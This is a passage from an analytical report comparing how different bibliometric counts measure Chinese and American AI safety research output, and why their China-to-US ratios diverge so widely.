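Some of the other figures fit a real increase in Chinese research. Between the two editions, Singapore's count rose from 39 to 112 and Hong Kong's from 46 to 98. Australia had at most 31 papers for 2024, when it was outside the top ten, and 84 in 2025. Researchers in all three places often work with colleagues in mainland China, and under full counting their joint papers would raise both China's total and their own. Better identification of authors' countries could also produce this pattern, but it would not explain the fall in the American count.

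American policy doesn't convincingly explain the fall either. Authors submitted most of the 2025 papers between August 2024 and May 2025, so cuts to research funding or new visa restrictions in 2025 would have come too late to affect most of them.

### The explanation Stanford HAI gives

Stanford HAI's only explanation is that the reversal is consistent with China's lead in total AI publications and in share of citations. That lead is much older than the reversal. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), China overtook the United States in its share of the world's AI conference papers in 2019. China also led in total AI publications in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), from the same edition in which the United States led in responsible AI by 669 papers to 268. China's general lead may help explain why it would eventually catch up, but not why the figures reversed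 between 2024 and 2025.

*China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (ciw.news, 2026), the news summary that spread the four numbers, calls the increase "a structural shift in research focus" and says Chinese institutions are publishing more on alignment, bias, interpretability and governance. Stanford HAI doesn't make that claim, and its data can't support it, because they don't show topics by country and "alignment" isn't a keyword. One year is also too short to establish a structural shift.

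Stanford's own publicity for the 2026 edition, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), listed twelve takeaways. They included China's lead in publication volume and citations, but not the reversal in responsible AI.

The figures are reasonable evidence that Chinese researchers had many more responsible AI papers accepted in 2025 than in 2024. They are weaker evidence that American output halved, because nothing else in the AI Index suggests such a large fall and the country data have changed before without explanation. A list of the 1,521 papers with the countries credited for each would resolve most of the doubt. Without one, a writer who cites the 812 and 394 should name the six conferences, include the 2024 figures and avoid assuming the change will continue.

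### What a conference count captures and what it misses

The six conferences cover a small part of the literature. They accepted 4,428 responsible AI papers from 2019 to 2024, about 8% of the number of AI safety articles that ETO counts for the same years, although the two definitions differ. The count leaves out journals, unaccepted preprints, and the main conferences on computer vision, language processing and computer security. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the count probably understates privacy research, because some of it appears at specialist meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

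Before 2025, China did worse against the US in this narrow selection than in ETO's broader count. The China-to-US ratio was 0.35 in the conference figures for 2019 to 2024, compared with 0.57 in ETO's count. China also did better in a broader search for responsible AI research. *Responsible AI: Portraits with Intelligent Bibliometrics* (2024) covers 17,799 articles published since 2015, and Chinese universities are prominent among the most productive institutions. A count of only the six conferences would miss much of their work. The study suggests that their prominence may partly be a response to the principles for responsible AI that China's science ministry released in June 2019.

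Reviewers have judged every paper in a conference count, and each paper normally lists its authors' institutions on the first page. The number of papers is also small enough to check by hand, unlike ETO's corpus. The count doesn't require access to Chinese databases, so it avoids one of the main gaps in ETO's data. But it includes Chinese researchers' work only if they choose to submit it to these conferences, in English, rather than to a Chinese journal.

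Acceptance rates also affect the comparison. Suppose Chinese researchers submit 2,000 papers and American researchers 1,000, and reviewers accept 20% of the Chinese papers and 30% of the American ones. The conferences then publish 400 Chinese papers and 300 American ones, a ratio of 1.33. A corpus that also includes preprints of the rejected papers would show a ratio of 2. Both ratios are correct, but the first covers only research that passed review at these venues.

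Peer review also affects the year in which a paper is counted. ETO counts a 2024 preprint in 2024, but Stanford HAI would count it in 2025 if that was when a conference accepted it. A paper that one conference rejects may reach the AI Index a year late, after its authors revise it and submit it elsewhere.

However, the conferences must have accepted many more papers overall in 2025, because the number of responsible AI papers rose 19% even though their share fell at five of the six conferences and barely changed at ICLR. That extra room makes the American fall more surprising. It also means that some of the growth in the count since 2019 reflects larger conferences rather than greater interest in responsible AI.

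Conference locations can't easily explain the reversal. Location can affect who submits, because conferences usually expect an author to present the paper, and travel costs or the risk of a visa refusal may deter some researchers, particularly Chinese researchers when the host is the United States. But none of the six conferences met in mainland China in 2024 or 2025. Of the four large ones, two met in North America in 2024 (AAAI and NeurIPS, both in Vancouver) and three in 2025 (AAAI in Philadelphia, ICML in Vancouver and NeurIPS mainly in San Diego). Only ICLR moved closer to China, from Vienna to Singapore. If location had made much difference, it would probably have helped American authors in 2025.

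## Concordia AI's hand-made count of frontier safety papers

Because Concordia AI counts only papers on frontier AI safety, its totals for China are much smaller than ETO's. They rose from about 6 papers a month in 2023 to 57 in April 2026. There are no Western figures to compare them with, so they can't show China's share of this research.

### The organisation and its reports

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk about the 2024 report, Ng described Concordia AI as a social enterprise, a business with a social aim. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker before moving to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. Tse has sat on committees for safety workshops at AAAI, one of the six conferences in the AI Index.

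Concordia AI takes part in the field it measures. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse, lists a risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute that features prominently in the count. It also lists an article Tse wrote for *Time* arguing that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must do so too. An organisation with that message has some reason to include borderline Chinese papers. Concordia AI reduces this risk by publishing its database, so anyone can check the list and object to particular entries.

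The first *State of AI Safety in China* came out in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and Tse shared it with other attendees. The second, published on 14 May 2024, sets out the rules of the count. Concordia AI updated its figures to December 2024 in *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review in its newsletter. Another full edition appeared in 2025, and Concordia AI released the latest on 14 July 2026, along with an interactive website. Research papers take up only one chapter of these reports, which also cover regulation, diplomacy, company practices and public opinion.

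The most recent figures below come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), a news article about the July 2026 report. A dash means there is no figure.

| Publication | Period | Chinese papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 report | – | – | 13 |
| May 2024 report | Seven months from April 2023 | about 6 | – |
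| May 2024 report | The following six months | nearly 15 | 11 |
| Early 2025 review | April to December 2023 | about 7 | – |
| Early 2025 review | January to mid-December 2024 | about 18 | 24 |
| July 2026 report | June 2025 | about 36 | – |
| July 2026 report | April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are averages over several months, while those for June 2025 and April 2026 each cover a single month and so are more erratic. Researchers tend to post preprints around conference deadlines, and chance alone would typically move a count of this size by six to eight papers. The rise from 36 to 57 is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

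### Which papers qualify

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* defines "frontier AI" by how general a system is and how much harm it could do. The term covers general-purpose models at least as advanced as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) or Meta's Llama 2 (2023), and specialised systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. It also excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because Concordia AI considers them specialised systems with little potential for harm. Concordia AI leaves out autonomous weapons as well, to keep to non-military risks.

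A paper or preprint on the safety of such a system qualifies if Chinese authors made a substantial contribution. The 2024 report doesn't define "substantial" with a number, such as half the authors, and refers readers to a guide in the database for the full method. Papers by international teams can qualify. One that the report highlights, on the dangers of using AI agents for scientific work, came from a team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

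Concordia AI counted only papers on frontier models because it wanted a clearly defined set with few doubtful cases. It acknowledges that this excludes many safety papers on smaller models. One area affected is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. The October 2023 report described extensive Chinese work on the subject, especially in computer vision. In the 2024 count, interpretability has far fewer papers than the other main research directions, partly because so much of that work uses models below the frontier. The count therefore understates how much interpretability research China produces overall.

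The restriction also affects the trend. In 2023, a university group studying safety might well have used a small language model or an image classifier. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were among the more capable models released by the end of that year, but many small, freely available models now outperform both. If Concordia AI has kept the same threshold, almost any language model universities use today will pass it. A group's papers could then enter the count because it switched to a newer model, even if it does no more safety research than before.

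Concordia AI's count can rise because Chinese researchers do more safety research or because they shift to studying frontier models, and the count alone can't show which happened. If they wrote 40 safety papers a month in 2023, including 6 on frontier models, and 60 a month in 2026, including 57 on frontier models, the count would have risen more than ninefold while total output rose by half. The totals of 40 and 60 are invented, and the real increase in safety research was probably larger.

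If Concordia AI has instead raised the threshold as models improved, the count would cover research on the most advanced models at the time. That would be closer to what most readers mean by "frontier", but a paper that qualified in 2023 might not meet the later threshold.

### What the papers are about

Concordia AI sorts the papers into research directions it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher. The examples come from Concordia AI's 2024 report.

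| Direction | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society | A ByteDance method for making a language model "unlearn" unwanted material |
| Robustness | Withstanding attacks and other outside disturbances | Hidden triggers that make shopping agents misbehave, from Peking University and WeChat AI |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks, misuse of science and deepfakes | Controls on the misuse of AI in chemistry, from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
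| Monitoring: evaluations | Testing for dangerous capabilities | A Shanghai AI Lab test with questions on biological harm, malware and manipulation |
| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining a model's internal behaviour | Reading a language model's representation of people's beliefs from its internal activity, from Peking University |
| Monitoring: other | Hidden triggers and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) | – |

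Alignment was the most common research direction in the 2024 report. Concordia AI found that alignment and robustness still dominated at the end of that year, while interpretability papers had grown in both number and share. In some of the newer interpretability papers, researchers looked for the neurons or layers that make a model refuse dangerous requests, in order to monitor or adjust them.

The boundaries between directions aren't firm. The definitions place hidden triggers, also called backdoors or trojans, under "other" monitoring, but the report discusses the paper on shopping agents under robustness. Small changes in the balance between directions could therefore come from how the papers were sorted.

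The descriptions of individual papers are more informative than the categories and show a change in subject matter. In October 2023, Concordia AI reported that Chinese tests of language models didn't focus on dangerous capabilities. By May 2024, it could cite a Tianjin University test for signs of power-seeking and self-awareness, as well as the Shanghai AI Lab test in the table. During 2024, Chinese researchers also published two studies on stopping people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and 17 papers with "agent" in the title.

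Western safety researchers would recognise these subjects as their own. The AI Index's keywords would miss some of them, and ETO's total mixes them with research on ordinary image classifiers. Concordia AI's count is therefore the most useful of the three for checking whether Chinese researchers work on the risks of advanced AI at all, and they clearly do.

### How a laboratory becomes a "key group"

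Concordia AI also lists the research groups that lead the work. It calls the last two or three people named on each paper "anchor" authors. In machine learning, the senior researchers who supervised a project are usually named last, and the student or junior researcher who did most of the work is named first. A group counts as "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the database.

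This rule favours groups with one dominant leader. A laboratory qualifies if one professor supervises three of its papers, but a larger laboratory with six papers would not qualify if three senior researchers had each supervised two. The rule also works less well for small teams, since the last two or three names on a three-author paper include most of the people who wrote it.

The first report had named 13 groups, and the second named 11. The fall came from a higher bar, since Concordia AI now required three frontier safety papers within about a year. It removed five groups that had published too little. It also merged two groups at Tsinghua University, because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both. Four groups joined the list: a ByteDance team, one laboratory each at Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and a language processing laboratory at Tsinghua.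 The calculation is

13 − 5 − 1 + 4 = 11.

Over the same period, the number of papers per month more than doubled, so anyone who cited only the two group totals would wrongly report a decline.

By December 2024, the list had grown to 24 groups under the same three-paper rule. Most of the new groups were from universities, but the number of company laboratories rose from two to five. The number of groups had doubled while the monthly number of papers held steady, and Concordia AI suggested this might mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main subject.

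A simpler explanation for at least part of the increase is that the database covered a longer period, about 13 months in May 2024 and more than 20 in December. Judging by the monthly averages, it grew from roughly 130 papers to 270. If a group could qualify with three papers from any point in the database, one that published a paper every six months would have fallen short in May and qualified in December without publishing any faster. The review doesn't mention a one-year limit, so it is hard to know how many of the 13 additional groups qualified this way.

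The July 2026 report lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. EconoTimes also reported that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one in ten of the papers. In ETO's count, Tsinghua is the most productive Chinese institution and appears on about 9% of China's articles. Shanghai AI Lab isn't among ETO's ten leading institutions, so it must appear on less than 5%. The lab apparently accounts for a much larger share of research on frontier models than of the broader field.

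Universities may dominate the count because safety researchers have few other places to work. In an essay for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued that China has little philanthropic money for independent safety researchers and few full-time jobs for them outside established institutions. The paper count is consistent with that argument but can't confirm it, because it doesn't cover funding or employment.

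Concordia AI also tried to judge the quality of the groups. In 2024, it checked whether their anchor authors had won or been finalists for best-paper awards at nine leading machine learning conferences, or appeared on a Stanford list of the most cited 2% of scientists in each field. Eight of the 11 groups had someone with at least one of these honours. Concordia AI calls the measures incomplete and slow to change, but takes them as a sign that the groups' future safety work is likely to be good. They are weak evidence for this, because a researcher can earn either honour for work unrelated to safety. ETO's figures for top-cited papers are more direct, because they cover the safety papers themselves.

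### Whether the rules stayed the same

Concordia AI seems to have selected papers in much the same way for its May 2024 report and its early 2025 review, judging by how well the published averages for 2023 and 2024 fit together. The May 2024 report implies about 42 papers for April to October 2023, and the review implies about 63 for April to December, which leaves roughly 21 for November and December. Subtracting those 21 from the nearly 90 papers in the six months to April 2024 leaves about 17 a month for January to April, close to the review's average of 18 for all of 2024.

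The later figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones because EconoTimes gives the results of the 2026 report without its selection rules. At least one rule may have changed, judging by the number of key groups. At 36 to 57 papers a month, a single year would add more than 500 papers, about twice as many as the entire database held in December 2024. Under the old three-paper rule, the list of groups should have grown a lot, but it grew only from 24 to 28. Concordia AI may have raised the threshold again, as it did in 2024, or the groups already on the list may have written most of the additional papers.

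Sources also differ on the 2023 starting point. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a later episode of the podcast, reports that Concordia AI's website showed a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, which it calls a more than tenfold rise. The mid-2026 figure agrees with the 57 papers for April, but the 2023 figure is lower than the averages of 6 and 7 that Concordia AI published at the time. The podcast may have been describing only the first months on the chart, when output was lowest, or Concordia AI may have later removed some 2023 papers under a stricter rule.

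The safest comparisons use two figures from the same publication. The May 2024 report shows the monthly average rising about two and a half times between the two halves of its 13-month period, and the early 2025 review shows a similar increase from 2023 to 2024. The 2026 report shows a rise of about 58% in ten months. Comparing the earliest figure with the latest gives an increase of eight or nine times, which is plausible but assumes that the criteria for counting a paper were the same in 2026 as in 2023.

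Output was steady during 2024, and Concordia AI wondered whether interest had levelled off after rising sharply in the two years following ChatGPT's release. It still expected the pace to continue in 2025, and thought it might increase if AI agents or robots drew more researchers to the subject. By June 2025, monthly output was twice the 2024 average.

### The missing Western count

Concordia AI's figures can't show whether China is catching up with the United States, because that also depends on how much American output grew. The Chinese count rose about eightfold, from 7 papers a month in 2023 to 57 in April 2026. If American researchers had written 20 comparable papers a month in 2023 and 200 in April 2026, the China-to-US ratio would have fallen from 0.35 to 0.29. If the American figure had risen only to 80, the ratio would have doubled to 0.71.

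Dividing Concordia AI's figures by a Western total from another source is also a mistake. Most of ETO's American articles might not meet Concordia AI's definition of frontier research, so the ratio would mainly reflect the difference between the two definitions.

A matching count would have to apply Concordia AI's rules to Western papers from the same months. The same people should judge both sets, ideally without seeing the authors' institutions until they have decided whether a paper qualifies, because they might favor laboratories they know. A second group should judge a sample independently, as in ETO's test, to show how often the two groups disagree.

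A comparable American count would also need a matching rule for joint papers. Concordia AI includes a paper by Chinese and American researchers if the Chinese contribution is substantial. An American count that included papers with a substantial American contribution would often include the same joint papers, so the two totals would overlap, as they do under full counting.

Whether to count work that never becomes a paper is a harder choice. Concordia AI counts papers and preprints, but Western AI companies and independent safety organisations publish some of their research only on their own websites. The Cognitive Revolution reported that Chinese researchers at one event presented work that drew on METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and other Western groups. Leaving out such organisations' web reports would lower the Western total, but including them would be unfair to China unless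 the count covered Chinese companies' websites just as thoroughly.

No one appears to have published a count that meets these conditions. The closest thing is a worldwide collection described in *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The collection began with about 350 papers that Claude, Anthropic's language model, found by looking for AI safety papers and existing lists of them. A search for papers that cited at least three of those found roughly 8,000, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently considered AI safety research. The collection includes each paper's authors and year, but to compare countries, someone would have to add the authors' affiliations and remove the papers that don't concern frontier models.

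Even then, how the author found the papers could distort the result. A paper enters the collection through its references, so one that mostly cites work outside the original 350 is easy to miss. If those 350 came mainly from American and British researchers, the collection would probably include a larger share of Western research than of Chinese research. The author acknowledges that the collection is biased by its starting set and underrepresents work that isn't on arXiv.

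Sampling would produce an estimate with less work. Someone with access to ETO's corpus could draw 500 Chinese and 500 American safety articles from the same years and apply Concordia AI's rules to each by hand. Suppose 12% of the Chinese articles and 20% of the American ones qualified. If ETO had 2,000 Chinese and 3,000 American articles for those years, the estimates would be 240 and 600 frontier papers, a China-to-US ratio of 0.40. With samples of this size, each percentage would have a margin of error of about three points. The gaps in ETO's data would also affect the estimate.

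## Counts of single research areas and institutions

Several smaller studies count only part of the field, such as one research topic or the papers of a few companies. In these counts, China's position depends heavily on the topic. Chinese researchers publish more than American researchers on attacks against machine learning systems and on privacy. The United States is ahead in AI governance research. In a count published in 2022, it was also far ahead in interpretability.

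### Three safety topics in 2022

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) compares countries on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback, so its designers don't have to specify it.

The two researchers worked at CSET and used its Map of Science, which sorts papers into clusters according to their citations. For example, a paper on stickers that make a car's software misread a stop sign will probably cite earlier work on fooling image classifiers, and so will many similar papers. These citations link the papers together, so they end up in the same cluster. A paper can join a cluster without using any particular keyword. Toner and Acharya found their clusters in four steps:

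1. They took keywords from three overviews of safety research, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
2. They listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They checked a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of papers were relevant.

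Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) | Order of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% | United States clearly ahead of China |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% | United States, EU close behind, China much further back |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 63–72% | United States, EU, China |

The estimates in the table are averages weighted by cluster size. Reward learning has a range because the brief gives two different estimates for two of its clusters. The brief charts national output and ranks the countries in words, but doesn't give percentage shares.

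American and Chinese output on robustness both grew quickly between 2018 and 2020. Most of this work was on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photo of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it an ostrich.

Chinese researchers showed much less interest in interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that European researchers did well in this area partly because of the EU's data protection law of 2016, which many people read as giving users a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

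China's third place in reward learning is weak evidence about its alignment research. Many of the papers are about robots that copy human demonstrations, and the aim was often to make the robots more responsive, not safer. Toner and Acharya themselves found the topic an awkward fit with AI safety.

The eight clusters also leave out much of the writing that people associate with AI safety. A separate cluster of 1,268 papers and books included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 list of research problems. Less than half of that cluster was AI research, so it failed the test in step 2, and the brief covers it only in an appendix.

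Toner and Acharya repeated their search of CSET's corpus, which still included China National Knowledge Infrastructure at the time, using Chinese translations of their keywords, and found no additional clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published on these topics in English or cited enough English-language work to appear in the same clusters. The check was informal and doesn't show how many Chinese-language papers the clusters contained, but it makes it less likely that a large body of Chinese safety research existed separately from the English-language literature in those years.

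This count can't be updated just by looking at the same clusters again, because CSET reorganised the map in August 2021, before the brief came out. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* later announced clusters based on similar wording as well as citations, because citations alone had sometimes grouped articles on very different subjects.

### Eighteen clusters of trustworthy AI research

CSET later published a broader study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), which looked for research on "trustworthy AI" using 13 terms from a risk management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The terms include "fairness", "privacy", "safety" and "security". The terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of the total.

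Many of those papers have nothing to do with trustworthy AI. For instance, a paper on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets may contain the word "safety". Toney and Probasco therefore used the keywords only to find clusters of papers, and kept the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained a keyword.

The two studies come from the same centre, use the same map and deal with related ideas, but the 18 clusters overlap little with the eight from 2022. Judging by the closest matches that Toner and Acharya list in the newer map, only four clusters appear in both studies, all three on robustness and one on interpretability. None of the reward learning clusters is among the 18. Toney and Probasco's other clusters cover subjects such as privacy, algorithmic fairness, attacks on robots, and ways of fooling face and iris scanners.

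ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years, about as many as ETO's AI safety count contained at the time. *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* then identified the leading countries. The United States and China led, but at least one European country was among the top three in 13 of the 18 clusters. India, Australia and Japan also reached the top three in some clusters.

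A tally of clusters gives a small cluster on iris scanners the same weight as a much larger one on federated learning, a method for training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A country could therefore lead in many small clusters and still publish fewer papers overall.

Chinese researchers are especially active in federated learning. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* narrowed a set of clusters to those with a Chinese affiliation on at least 10% of articles, among other conditions. Two of the three remaining clusters involved federated learning. Because 10% is a low threshold, this is evidence of substantial Chinese participation but not of a Chinese lead.

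Smaller institutions can also lead in a specialised cluster. According to ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 3*, the French engineering school EURECOM published the most on privacy in speech data. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University was in the top three for federated learning and for neural network watermarking, which lets owners prove a model is theirs. More than 100 institutions appeared in at least one cluster's top ten.

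### Attacks on machine learning systems

Newer figures put China ahead in one of the largest areas of safety research. In 2026, ETO added a page to its dashboard on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. ETO gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| | China | United States | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 8,984 | 6,064 | 1.48 |
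| Share of articles worldwide | 27% | 18% | – |
| Growth in yearly output | 105% | −9% | – |
| Top-cited papers | 1,084 | 854 | 1.27 |
| Citations per article | 25.9 | 43.3 | – |

India is third with 3,848 articles, well ahead of the United Kingdom's 1,405. Chinese articles are slightly less likely than American ones to be top-cited (12% against 14%), but China publishes so many more that it still has the most top-cited papers. Nine of the ten most productive organisations are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University.

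In the 2022 brief, by contrast, American papers on robustness clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. Growth in Chinese output explains much of the difference. If output in each country changed at a steady pace, ETO's totals imply about 980 Chinese and 1,060 American articles in 2019, compared with about 2,010 and 960 in 2024. The two sources also group papers differently, so their counts could differ even for the same year.

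The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank in Canberra, reached a similar result with different data. Its Critical Technology Tracker compares countries' research on dozens of technologies. *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023) covers 23 of them that matter to AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. One is "adversarial AI – reverse engineering", which ASPI classes as advanced cyber technology.

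ASPI wrote a search query for each technology and ran it on Web of Science, a commercial database that ETO has since dropped. ASPI counts only the most-cited 10% of papers and uses fractional counting. For 2018 to 2022, China had 30.9% of the credit in adversarial AI and the United States had 25.1%, a China-to-US ratio of 1.23. ETO's ratio for top-cited papers is almost the same, although ETO uses a different database, period and counting rule.

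Fractional shares can be added, and those of the three AUKUS countries total 33.7%, slightly more than China's. China therefore led the United States, but not the West as a whole, in highly cited work on adversarial AI.

ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk as "medium" only if the leading country has at least twice the share of its nearest rival and at least five of the top ten institutions. China had seven of the top ten institutions in adversarial AI, but its lead over the United States was too small, so ASPI rated the risk as low. The top institution was the University of California, which ASPI counts as one institution. ETO usually lists the university's campuses separately, which may be why none appears in ETO's top ten for adversarial machine learning.

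ASPI has since updated the tracker. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, a March 2026 article on ASPI's commentary site, reports that China led in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025 and that its share had risen in every one of them. China's share in adversarial AI is therefore probably above 30.9% now. However, ASPI (2025) now directs readers looking for the leading countries and institutions in each technology to a sign-up form and a pricing page. Anyone who cites the 30.9% should say that it covers only highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022.

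### Privacy, governance and language models

China has a similar lead in privacy research. On its page for AI and information privacy, ETO counts 1,781 articles from China and 1,255 from the United States between 2019 and 2024, a ratio of 1.42. The ratio is almost identical for top-cited papers, at 260 to 185. Output grew 504% in China and 183% in the United States. Stanford HAI counts privacy research and ETO's safety count mostly leaves it out, so the choice of definition affects China's position here too.

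The order is reversed in governance research. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counts papers on the governance of nine types of AI system. The United States was first or joint first for eight of the nine types and published the most overall, followed by China, the United Kingdom and Australia.

This ranking is based on few papers. The United States had 10 papers on systems that manage workers, and China had 7. On critical infrastructure, the United States had 5 and China had 3. Each country had 13 on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A few more papers could change the order for most types, so the American lead in governance is much less certain than China's lead in adversarial machine learning.

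The United States also leads in one count of research on large language models, the subject of much recent safety work. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks it first and China second by number of papers throughout the period from 2019 to 2024. Papers from both countries often deal with reasoning, efficient ways to adapt a model, and reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that models make up. Chinese researchers concentrate more on models that handle both images and text, and American researchers on applications and how to write prompts.

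That study counts research on language models in general, so it can't show who publishes more on their safety. But if American researchers publish more on language models, they may well publish more on those models' risks too, even though China publishes far more AI research overall.

Language models could also make it easier to count safety papers by topic. ETO already uses one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to identify articles on language models and on chips. It asks the model to summarise each article in one sentence, then to classify the summary. ETO still uses its older classifier for AI safety. With a similar pair of prompts, it could sort its safety articles into robustness, interpretability, alignment and other topics, and report each country's output on each topic. Researchers would still need to check a sample from each country by hand.

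### Safety papers from AI companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counts 61 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That is about two a month for the three companies combined. The count includes work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse.

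That selection is much narrower than ETO's, which includes 363 AI safety articles from Google alone over six years. It is more like Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers, though most of the groups in that count are at universities.

IAPS sorted the papers into eight approaches and looked for gaps. It found few or no papers on three subjects that it also expected companies to have little reason to take up later:

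- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks when several AI systems interact
- "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- safety by design, which aims to build systems that are safe from the start

IAPS acknowledges that companies may have good reasons to keep some research secret, for example if it would help people get around their safeguards.

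A matching Chinese study would need to cover the companies that build China's leading general-purpose models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would be a reasonable equivalent of the three Western developers. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu AI also build such models, and a study that left them out could miss a good deal of research. ByteDance, for instance, has one of the key groups on Concordia AI's list.

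Five of the ten companies with the most articles on adversarial machine learning in ETO's count are Chinese: Tencent (128 articles), Alibaba (125), Baidu (52), Huawei (44) and State Grid (36). Choosing companies by number of articles would be a poor way to select leading model developers, because the list includes State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network and isn't a leading developer, but leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

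The same list does show that Chinese companies can publish a lot of safety research on topics that suit them. The five Chinese companies published 385 articles and the five American companies 451, a ratio of 0.85. Among ETO's ten leading companies in AI safety as a whole, the ratio is only 0.27.

Anyone designing the Chinese study would also have to decide whether to include Shanghai AI Lab, which builds its own models but isn't a company. Including it would raise the Chinese total considerably, and IAPS's count includes no equivalent Western institute. The study would also need to use the same rule in both countries for papers that company staff write with university researchers.

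### How far China's position depends on the topic

China's lead in adversarial machine learning is hard to reconcile with its position in AI safety as a whole. ETO's definition of AI safety includes robustness to attacks, yet ETO counts more Chinese articles on adversarial machine learning (8,984) than on all of AI safety (6,772). The safety count must therefore omit at least 2,212 of the Chinese adversarial articles, about a quarter.

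The mismatch arises because ETO uses a different method for narrower research topics than its safety classifier. It compares the text of each article with Wikipedia's description of the topic and gives the article a relevance score. ETO warns that this method sometimes gives questionable results for individual articles. For example, it might pick up papers on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images that usually has nothing to do with attacks. The safety classifier may also miss some research on attacks.

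ETO doesn't report how many articles are in both sets, so the table uses hypothetical overlaps to show what the Chinese lead implies for the rest of the field. It subtracts the shared articles from each country's safety count, assuming that the same percentage of each country's adversarial articles is in that count.

| Adversarial articles also in the safety count | China's other safety articles | US other safety articles | China-to-US ratio |
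|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,772 | 11,829 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 4,526 | 10,313 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 2,280 | 8,797 | 0.26 |

The more adversarial articles the safety count includes, the further China trails in the remaining topics, which include interpretability, fairness and alignment. If it included half of them, American researchers would have published almost four times as much as Chinese researchers on those remaining topics.

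The 2022 brief fits this pattern, since China did much better in robustness than in interpretability. But its data end around 2020, before ChatGPT, and Concordia AI has since found that interpretability makes up a growing share of Chinese frontier safety papers. The evidence that China trails in interpretability is several years older than the two recent, largely independent counts that show it leading on attacks.

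## Why the counts disagree

Depending on the count, China publishes less than a third as many AI safety papers as the United States or more than twice as many. The table compares the counts. It gives no ratio for Concordia AI's count because that count doesn't include American papers.

| Count | Corpus | Topic rule | Country rule | Years | China | United States | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
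| ETO, first release | Articles with an English title or abstract | Classifier, broad definition of AI safety | Full counting | 2017–2022 | 12% | 40% | 0.30 |
| ETO, second release | Same | Same | Same | 2018–2023 | 12% | 30% | 0.40 |
| ETO, current release | Same | Same | Same | 2019–2024 | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) | 0.57 |
| Stanford HAI, AI Index | Papers accepted by six conferences | Keywords for responsible AI | Not stated, apparently full counting | 2024 | 322 (25%) | 788 (62%) | 0.41 |
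| Stanford HAI, AI Index | Same | Same | Same | 2025 | 812 (53%) | 394 (26%) | 2.06 |
| Concordia AI | Papers and preprints | Frontier AI safety, selected by hand | Substantial Chinese contribution | April 2026 | 57 | – | None |

The highest ratio is nearly seven times the lowest, mostly because of the AI Index figure for 2025. The other ratios range from 0.30 to 0.57, all with the United States well ahead.

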